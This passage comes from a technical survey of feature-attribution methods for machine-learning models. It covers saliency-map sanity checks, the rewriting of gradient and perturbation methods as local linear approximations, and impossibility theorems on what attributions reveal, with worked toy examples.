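Passing proves much less, because a program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. A method whose maps change when a network's weights are randomized may also fail to reveal smaller faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training images mislabelled. For each mislabelled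 image, they compared this network's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried, including the plain gradient, so the maps would be little help in finding the wrong labels.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images used in the 2018 test were a poor choice. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an accurate map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network might reasonably do so too. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they usually have one central object. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

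They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should look different from the outline of everything in the picture:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether an image was complete.
- They added shapes to the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape.
- They put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from one group of classes determined the label.

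On all of these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these results to prefer one method over the other.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation isn't a pure edge detector, because an edge detector would have outlined the baboon too. But Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps compared by eye, which is the kind of judgement the 2018 paper warned against. Their result also doesn't help the doctor with the hand X-ray, because explaining an ordinary photograph or scan requires a method that responds to training on that kind of image. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map has to depend on the model. They conclude that,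 once researchers choose the tasks carefully, the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Are the randomisation and the similarity scores fair?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, first showed that the randomisation test disagrees with another test of salience maps. They took the 30 patches of a photograph that a map scored highest, replaced them one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the network's score fell. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranks guided backpropagation below those last three methods.

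One cause is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If one patch is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Gradients in deep networks are naturally noisy, so a gradient map may score well partly because of its noise and not because it follows the network closely.

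The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low value whether the upper layers are trained or random. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, then under random weights the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks, such as ResNet, also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

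These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly while the lower layers are intact. They explain less about the hand X-ray, where every weight was random. The blurring test may also favour guided backpropagation, because a map that marks edges will highlight the patches where blurring removes the most. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods whose maps do.

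Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first revision averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the bottom up. With less noise to help them, gradient maps looked more similar before and after randomisation, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrank slightly. The second revision drops the comparison of two maps. It randomises the whole network at once and computes

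(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before,

where complexity is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range. A random network should produce a less orderly map, so a higher result is better.

Under this second revision, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten as passing the yes-or-no version. They also scored the tests' reliability by checking that small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. The original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too low to treat either ranking as settled.

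How much a salience map appears to change when a network's weights are randomised can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared maps from the SplitLRP method before and after. The maps hardly changed by rank correlation (about 1.00) or HOG similarity (about 0.99), but changed considerably by SSIM (about 0.45 to 0.56).

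*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a disagreement in the other direction, in a medical image classifier that produces its own salience maps. After full randomisation of the weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the most salient tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the lists (5, 5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their largest values are at opposite ends.

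Researchers still use the test, with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises layers from the top but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomises all the weights of a weather model at once and uses the similarity between maps from two random networks as a baseline. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the integrated gradients maps from the trained network and a random network were less similar than those from two random networks. This is better evidence that training changed the map than a low similarity score alone.

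*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using a random network as the null hypothesis for every kind of explanation, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. The paper calls this comparison "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can all fit a trained network better than a random one. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

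### The same test for a linear proxy

A linear proxy such as LIME gets its weights from the network's outputs. If nothing limits the number of features, the weights are

(ZᵀΠZ)⁻¹ZᵀΠy,

where Z is the table of ones and zeros describing the altered copies, Π contains their closeness weights and y lists the network's scores. Randomising the network changes only y, so the proxy's weights generally change with it. They don't respond to every change, however. The three functions at the end of the previous section had different scores but the same equally weighted fit, (½, ½).

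LIME's picture depends less on the network, because the superpixels come from the photograph alone and tend to follow the edges of objects. An untrained network with 1,000 classes might give "dog" a score of about 0.001 whichever parts of the photograph LIME hides. The five superpixels that the Python package highlights would then have weights near zero, but the picture could still show a cut-out ear. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that the program draws superpixels without any understanding of the image, and that even highlighting the right location doesn't show whether the model has learned the right features.

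In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ran a related test of LIME. For pictures of clothing, they compared LIME's maps from a network trained on clothing with its maps from networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The maps had an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.72 with the originals, but the rank correlation was never above 0.18, so they kept some visual similarity while the order of importance changed almost completely. Superpixels can't fully explain the similarity, since plain gradient maps, which don't use them, had an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70.

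Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) ran the random-weights test in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, using a version of LIME that switches instruments in a recording on and off. They trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano using recordings in which drums always accompanied the guitar. When they moved the drums to the piano recordings, accuracy fell from over 99% to under 13%, and LIME ranked the drums as the main reason for nearly every piano recording misclassified as guitar. On ten untrained networks, the most important instrument varied at random. Haunschmid and colleagues stress that a single explanation would have revealed little, because LIME returns weights for any network and they may look reasonable by chance. The difference between trained and untrained networks appeared only when they counted how often each instrument ranked first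 over many recordings.

A high fidelity score doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one either, because a weighted sum may fit even a random network closely near one input. But since a proxy makes predictions, a tester can fit one proxy to the trained network and another to a random one, then measure how well each predicts the trained network's scores on fresh copies of the input. If the random network's proxy does just as well, the explanation contains nothing that depends on training. Comparing predictions instead of pictures avoids both the superpixel borders and the choice between SSIM and rank correlation.

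## Eight methods rewritten as linear approximations

The numbers behind several kinds of salience map are the weights of a linear approximation, even though the methods weren't designed to fit one. These maps therefore make predictions that can be compared, which salience maps don't usually seem to do. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that a gradient method and a close relative of LIME match exactly.

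### Averaging slopes and fitting a line

SmoothGrad, a gradient method, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients computed at those copies. C-LIME (Continuous LIME), a variant of LIME, draws noisy copies in the same way but uses least squares to fit a weighted sum to the network's scores on them, without using gradients. If both methods use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of the same width σ, they return the same weights given enough copies.

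The proof is easiest to follow with a single input value x. Let a be a noisy copy of x and p(a) the height of the bell curve at a. The slope of the bell curve is p′(a) = −p(a)(a − x)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

average of f′(a) = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = ∫ f(a) (a − x)/σ² × p(a) da = cov(a, f(a)) / σ².

This result is known as Stein's lemma. The covariance cov(a, f(a)) measures how much a and f(a) rise and fall together. The slope of a least-squares line is this covariance divided by the variance of a, which is σ². So the average slope of f equals the slope of the fitted line, even if f is strongly curved. With several features, the same argument gives Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)) for both methods, where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise.

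In the two-cat example from earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), each entry of the gradient is 1 when a noisy copy has x₁ + x₂ below 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum x₁ + x₂ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2σ. The weight on each cat is the probability that this sum falls below 1, which is Φ(−1/(√2σ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. C-LIME's linear model also has a constant term, which makes its prediction at the original input equal to the average score of the noisy copies.

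| Noise σ | Weight on each cat | Prediction for both cats (actual score 1) | Prediction for no cats (actual score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

As σ grows further, the weight approaches 0.5, because about half of all copies fall on the slope. As σ shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient, as *GLIME* also notes, and the weight is 0. A SmoothGrad map contains only the second column of this table, so someone who sees 0.24 can't tell that the line behind it predicts 0.80 for the photograph it is meant to explain. At σ = 1, many copies also contain a cat that is less than invisible or more than fully visible, which the formula allows but no photograph could show.

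The theorem covers C-LIME, not LIME as people normally run it. C-LIME doesn't use on/off features, weight copies by their closeness to the input, or limit the number of features in the explanation. It doesn't need the weights because its Gaussian noise already keeps most copies near the input.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave matching explanations on small neural networks, including one that predicted the bankruptcy of Polish companies and one that predicted whether online shoppers would buy something. The two agreed after about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the paper's guarantees require. SmoothGrad settled faster, probably because one gradient contains a rate for every feature, while one run of the network gives C-LIME a single number.

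They also proved that moving the input by a distance r changes either explanation by at most r × M/(2σ), where M is the length of the largest gradient. So wider noise gives steadier explanations, but not always more accurate ones. The wide-noise line in the table is the least accurate of the three at the original input.

### One definition for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They define a local function approximation as the simple model g that minimises

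the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random disturbances ξ drawn from Z.

Here x₀ is the input to explain, and the neighbourhood Z determines which altered copies of it count. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on a copy. Han and colleagues require the average loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree on every copy. Without this condition, any list of numbers would satisfy the definition, because the loss could be defined as the distance from that list.

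They then show that eight existing methods return the weights of such a g, with g always a weighted sum.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
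| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a random number very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Features switched on and off, mostly copies close to the input | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched on and off, mostly nearly full or nearly empty copies | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Squared error |

The gradient-matching loss is ‖∇f − ∇g‖², the squared distance between the gradients of the network and of the simple model. The simple model is a weighted sum, so its gradient is its list of weights at every point. The weights that minimise the loss over all the copies are therefore the average of the network's gradients at those copies. If the copies are made with Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients, the copies lie on the line from a black image to the photograph, and differentiating with respect to the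 multiplier introduces an extra factor of x₀.

For the two cats, the best weight is ½, as before. The remaining loss is ¼ for each cat, because the network's slope is always 0 or 1, never ½. This loss measures how badly a straight line fits, but users of integrated gradients software don't see it because the method doesn't need it.

Matching gradients also leaves the intercept undetermined. Near (1, 1), a slope of zero fits both a model that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0. Han and colleagues suggest setting the intercept to f(0), which is right if f is linear. In the two-cat example, however, combining this intercept with the plain gradient gives a proxy that predicts 0 for a photograph with both cats. The intercept from the Taylor expansion, f(x₀) − wᵀx₀, gives the correct prediction of 1.

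LIME and Kernel SHAP need little rewriting. Giving a copy half the weight has the same effect as drawing it half as often, so the closeness weights can become part of the neighbourhood. *GLIME* shows that when D² counts the missing pieces, LIME's weighted fit equals an unweighted one that keeps each piece with probability e^(1/σ²)/(1 + e^(1/σ²)). The medium kernel in the "not good" example halved a copy's weight for each missing word, which is equivalent to keeping each word with probability 2/3.

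Occlusion fits the definition less neatly, because its weighted sum approximates the drop in the score rather than the score itself. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still repeats the list and describes the framework as covering "at least eight" methods.

### Their objections to LIME

Han and colleagues credit LIME with the idea of local approximation but argue that the published algorithm doesn't properly carry it out. A network that classifies photographs takes pixel values, while LIME's proxy takes a list of ones and zeros. Two functions with different kinds of input can't be equal, so Han and colleagues call this "not true function approximation". The same objection applies to Kernel SHAP and occlusion when the original inputs are continuous.

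They also object that, as far as they know, LIME software fits the proxy to all of its altered copies without setting any aside for validation and testing. A proxy with 100 superpixels and a constant can match any 101 copies perfectly, whatever the network outputs. With 1,000 copies, the package's default for images, the risk of overfitting is smaller, but an ordinary least-squares fit of 100 weights to 1,000 random scores would still have an R² of about 0.1 on average. This is easy to fix, since testing on fresh copies only requires more runs of the network.

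### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another, unless the network f itself belongs to the family G of simple models. The theorem depends on a distance d(f, G) between the two. Each model in G has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest losses.

For the two cats, no weighted sum with a constant can come closer than 0.25 to the network's output on all four on/off copies. The sum's predictions for "both cats" and "no cats" always add up to the same total as its predictions for "first cat" and "second cat", but the network's actual outputs for these pairs add up to 1 and 2. The errors on the four copies must account for this difference of 1, so at least one prediction is off by 0.25 or more.

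According to the theorem, however small an explanation's error is in the neighbourhood it was fitted to, there is another neighbourhood of the same input, x₀, where its largest loss is at least d(f, G). In the proof, this new neighbourhood is the straight line from x₀ to the input where the explanation's loss is largest. The line includes that input, so the largest loss on the line is the explanation's largest loss anywhere, which can't be smaller than d(f, G).

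For the two cats, the plain gradient's proxy always predicts 1, which is exact near (1, 1). Its worst input is (0, 0), with no cats, where the error reaches 1, four times the minimum of 0.25. The line therefore consists of photographs in which both cats fade out together.

The proof is short because the new neighbourhood can be as large as necessary. If the proxy fails on a black image, that doesn't matter to a user who only cares about faint changes. The theorem also doesn't show that a rival explanation would do better where this one fails. On the line of fading cats, for example, even the best weighted sum is off by 0.25 somewhere. But Han and colleagues rightly conclude that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation before choosing a neighbourhood.

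### Can the method recover a linear model?

Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery for choosing among methods. A method passes if, when the network is itself a weighted sum, some setting of the noise makes the explanation match that sum exactly.

For continuous inputs, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recover the weights of a linear model. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For an applicant with two missed payments, they give −6, although the credit formula's weight for missed payments is −3. A small change to the loss removes the multiplication: g receives the altered input x_ξ instead of the disturbance ξ. Integrated gradients then becomes a plain average of gradients along the line.

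This change doesn't fix another problem with on/off copies, which is that they test only two values of a feature and miss how the score changes between them. Take f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The score is 0 whether the feature is present or absent, so an on/off method gives the feature an effect of zero, even though the score rises to 1 at x = ½.

The paper recommends C-LIME, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion for binary data. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as number of children, so users would have to define a new method for these by choosing a suitable neighbourhood.

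This advice is sensible for someone who wants the model's weights, but less convincing as a general rule. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are designed to divide up a score, so failing to return the weights isn't a defect in them. Passing the model recovery test also proves little about a real network, which isn't linear. Han and colleagues call model recovery a sanity check.

They tested their theory on two datasets. One has 2,938 yearly records of countries' life expectancy, with 20 features, and the other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained 100 test cases using 1,000 altered copies.

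- Seven of the methods, as implemented in Meta's Captum library, gave nearly the same attributions as the corresponding fits in the framework.
- On the linear regression, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered weight times value.
- When the researchers set the features ranked least important to zero, those last five methods were best at picking features that didn't matter. When they added noise to the features instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best.

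The networks were an easy case for linear approximation. On the credit data, they were right 75% of the time and the logistic regression 74%, so the networks probably had little curvature that a linear approximation would miss.

The last result, which Han and colleagues present as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, has a simpler explanation. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear score by the weight times the feature's value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. If an applicant has no missed payments, setting that feature to zero doesn't change their score, but adding noise to it does. The researchers report the same pattern for the linear regression, where the theorem doesn't apply. So the result mainly shows that methods do better on a test when they return the quantity it measures, which means that whoever picks the test can decide which method wins.

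### LIME on photographs and integrated gradients

LIME and integrated gradients are both in the table, but with different neighbourhoods and losses. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, asked how close their answers are in practice. They proved that LIME's weights settle down as the number of altered photographs grows, and worked out the values they approach. If the model is a weighted sum of pixel values, the weight of a superpixel approaches

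the sum over its pixels of (model's weight) × (original value − replacement value).

The kernel width doesn't appear in this formula because a linear model has the same slope at every distance from the input. But the replacement for a missing superpixel matters a great deal. By default, LIME uses the superpixel's own average colour. Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.4, each with a model weight of 2. With a black replacement, LIME gives the superpixel 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.6, which is what these pixels contribute to the score. The average colour is 0.65, so the default gives 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.

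A deep network isn't a weighted sum, so Garreau and Mardaoui replaced it with a linear approximation. They averaged the network's gradients along the line from the replacement image to the photograph and used the averages as the approximation's weights. The formula then gives exactly the integrated gradients, summed over each superpixel. LIME's results for the real network aren't guaranteed to match those for the approximation, so they compared the two on 1,000 images per network.

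The comparison used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the five top superpixels from each method. The index is the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two lists that share three superpixels have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. Random lists would score about 0.05 on the larger photographs.

| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five superpixels |
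|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Three deeper networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet contest photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet contest photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet contest photographs | 0.35 |

LIME and integrated gradients agree almost perfectly on a simple network, but on InceptionV3 they typically share only two or three of their top five superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the weights differ considerably even where the lists overlap. Integrated gradients could therefore give a preview of LIME with less computation, using 20 gradients instead of 1,000 runs, but the two aren't interchangeable. The connection fails for a random forest because its score is flat between jumps, which makes every integrated gradient zero, while LIME still returns useful weights.

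Their guarantee that LIME converges is also very loose. The number of copies it requires includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. In their simulations on simple models, 1,000 copies were enough for LIME's weights to match the formulas closely.

### Infidelity scores any attribution as a forecast

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues had already treated attributions as linear models in another way in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). They introduced infidelity, the average squared error of the drops in score that an attribution predicts. Because it compares changes in the score rather than the scores themselves, it needs no intercept. It can be used on any list of attributions, regardless of the method that produced them.

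For the two cats, the result depends on which changes the tester makes. The last column of the table averages over three equally likely changes: removing the first cat, the second cat, or both.

| Attribution | Removing one cat | Removing both | Average over the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (⅓, ⅓) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The attribution (⅓, ⅓) has the lowest possible average squared error, although it isn't exactly right about any of the changes and none of the five methods applied to this function earlier returns it. Yeh and colleagues derive a general formula for the best attribution under any distribution of changes, and show that it reproduces several known methods. For extremely small changes to one feature at a time, the formula gives the gradient. For removing one feature at a time, it gives occlusion once the result is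 multiplied by the input. For removing random groups with Kernel SHAP's weights, the same multiplication gives the Shapley values. If the only change is a jump to a single baseline, every attribution with the sum property is equally good.

They also scored existing methods on real networks by removing square patches from images. The scores are in squared units of each network's output, so they are comparable only within a column.

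| Attribution, multiplied by the input minus the baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Fitted to this test | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The method in the last row scores best because its attributions minimise the quantity the test measures. The other rows are more informative. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation predicts better than the gradient and integrated gradients, even though it isn't derived from an approximation to the network. On CIFAR-10, three different methods have almost the same score, possibly because all three predict hardly any change. Scoring an all-zero attribution would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

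Adding SmoothGrad's noise improved the forecasts. In a separate test on MNIST, with changes towards a noisy baseline, it lowered the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The match with C-LIME would suggest this improvement, because SmoothGrad's weights come from a line fitted over a wider area.

Yeh and colleagues then checked whether lower infidelity helps people. Each picture had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and each of two networks used only one half. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the network was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which is no better than guessing. However, the best attribution was computed by removing exactly the left half or the right half, so it was tailored to the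 question people had to answer, and the other explanations weren't.

### Salience maps with and without a proxy behind them

The results above suggest replacing the 2018 survey's division between salience maps and linear proxies with three groups.

| Group | Methods | How the numbers relate to a linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit proxies | LIME, C-LIME, Kernel SHAP | The software fits a weighted sum and returns its weights |
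| Salience methods that are proxies in disguise | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | The numbers equal the weights of a weighted sum that nobody fitted |
| Salience methods with no known proxy behind them | Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, FullGrad, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation | The framework of Han and colleagues doesn't cover them |

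Han and colleagues leave out the methods in the last row for different reasons. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. An approximation to a function can depend only on the function, so neither method is an approximation in their sense. They exclude guided backpropagation and DeconvNet because earlier theoretical work found that their maps don't depend on the model. They put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad (which also counts the fixed offsets inside neurons) in the same category. But Grad-CAM's maps visibly changed in the randomisation tests, which is hard to reconcile with placing it there.

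They also exclude maps of absolute values. Taking absolute values in the credit formula changes the weight on missed payments from −3 to 3, and no choice of neighbourhood can restore the minus sign. So the gradient computed for the 2013 salience map amounts to a linear proxy, but the published picture doesn't, because it shows absolute values.

A method outside this framework can still be meaningful. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, find a common form for 14 methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They split the score into the effects of individual features and the joint effects of several features, and describe each method by how it assigns these effects to features. The two cats have separate effects of 1 each and a joint effect of −1, which add up to the score of 1.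 The Shapley value gives each cat its own effect and half of the joint one, 1 − ½ = ½. Occlusion gives each cat its own effect and all of the joint one, 1 − 1 = 0.

Deng and colleagues also propose a test of faithfulness, in which a method must divide every joint effect exactly once among the features involved. This test favours different methods from model recovery. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and one version of DeepLIFT pass it, whereas Han and colleagues recommend against the standard form of integrated gradients for continuous data and leave out DeepLIFT. Both sets of theorems can be correct, because one test checks whether a method recovers the model's weights and the other checks whether it divides the model's score fairly. Putting the methods into a common form clarifies the difference between the tests but doesn't settle which one to use.

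### Why the old distinction is still useful

A salience map is mathematically a proxy, but that doesn't help a reader who receives only the map, without the intercept, the neighbourhood or the typical error. LIME's software at least computes an intercept and an R², while a library can draw a SmoothGrad map without computing either.

Sarpong and Commey argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a checklist of ten things that studies should report, including the baseline, the distribution of altered inputs, any rescaling or removal of signs before display, and a measure of faithfulness or stability. A study that reported all of these for an integrated gradients map would give readers most of what they need to use the map as a proxy. Such reporting is not yet common, so "salience map" is still a fair description of what most people get.

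Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why the bank refused them credit. It computes Shapley values for groups of related features, comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, and gives the groups with the largest values as the reasons. A Kernel SHAP fit to the same scores would have these values as its weights, so the reasons come from a linear proxy. But the letter only has to name the reasons, so the applicant may not see the weights. Shapley values can be wrong about the effect of changing one thing, as the two cats showed. An applicant who received them might still think they told her how far one fewer missed payment would move her score, so sending them without their error might mislead her more than the list of reasons alone.

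## What an attribution lets a reader infer about the model

An applicant who sees a positive attribution for her income may conclude that earning more would raise her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for a cancer trial had no effect on its survival results. Both conclusions are about how the model's output would change, which goes beyond the attribution itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for two of the most popular attribution methods, such conclusions are not guaranteed to be better than guesses.

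### A test with two possible answers

Inferring a model's behavior from an attribution can be treated as a hypothesis test. The reader sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. One common question is whether the model's score rises or falls as a feature increases, which matters to someone who wants a different decision. Another is whether the score responds at all to a particular feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model should ignore.

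The reader needs a rule that turns the attribution into an answer, possibly with the help of a coin. For the question of direction, two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- *Specificity* is the probability of answering "rises" when the score does rise, for whichever such model makes this probability lowest.
- *Sensitivity* is the probability of answering "falls" when the score does fall, again for the least favourable model.

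A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who always answers "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. The two values always add up to 1 for guessing, so a rule is only guaranteed to beat guessing if its total is higher.

### Four models and one applicant

The table shows four invented models that a lender might use to score an applicant on income alone. Their scores change in a straight line between the listed incomes. The applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

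| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 20,000 | Score at 40,000 | Score at 60,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.4 | Score rises |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.4 | Score falls |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.4 | No change |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Score rises |

When income is the only feature, the sum property requires its attribution to equal the difference between the score at 40,000 and the score at 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give income the same attribution.

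Models A and B have the same attribution but respond to a raise in opposite ways. If a reader who sees +0.4 answers "rises" with probability q, the reader is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. The specificity is therefore at most q and the sensitivity at most 1 − q, so their total can't exceed 1. Conversely, models A and D behave identically near the applicant but have attributions with opposite signs.

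The theorem extends this argument to models with many features. It covers every method that has the sum property and is "linear", which here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does the usual form of SHAP, which averages Shapley values over baselines drawn from the data. The theorem applies only if the baseline includes values outside the range the reader is asking about, and if the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

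Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Bilodeau and colleagues construct this model by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing its slope elsewhere until the average over the baseline produces the attribution they want. This theorem concerns the region right around the input, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem in the previous section only guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one.

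The theorem is about what a reader can infer from methods that have both the sum property and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Later papers sometimes describe it inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no method can have both properties.

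### Why the gradient escapes, and how far

The gradient at 40,000 distinguishes models A, B and C, and it is the same for A and D. It doesn't depend on a baseline, so distant changes to the function can't affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives a perfect rule for deciding whether the score responds to sufficiently small changes in the input. SHAP and integrated gradients do no better than guessing on this question, however small the changes are.

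How small a change must be to count as "sufficiently small" depends on the model. The function Kx² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0 for every K, but moving x to 0.01 raises the function by 0.0001 if K is 1 and by 1 if K is 10,000. In the proof, the size of the change depends on the model, but the proposition is worded as if one size works for all differentiable models. The proposition needs a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, and a reader who doesn't know that limit can't tell how far to trust the gradient.

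The gradient can be badly wrong for larger changes. In model B, extending the slope at an income of 40,000 down to zero predicts a score of 1.0, but the actual score is 0.2.

### Wrong signs on average

Bilodeau and colleagues also examined an average case, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often a typical reader would be wrong. For example, the models might be f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input to explain might be x = 1. If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens for 31% of the models. The paper's general result is that, for similar models and baselines, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

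However, a reader who knew that the model belonged to this family could calculate a exactly from the attribution 0.36a − 1. Since a determines the slope, that reader would never be wrong. The usual way of reading the attribution's sign ignores this information. In the theorem, by contrast, the reader knows so little about the model that no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to help.

### Tests on trained networks

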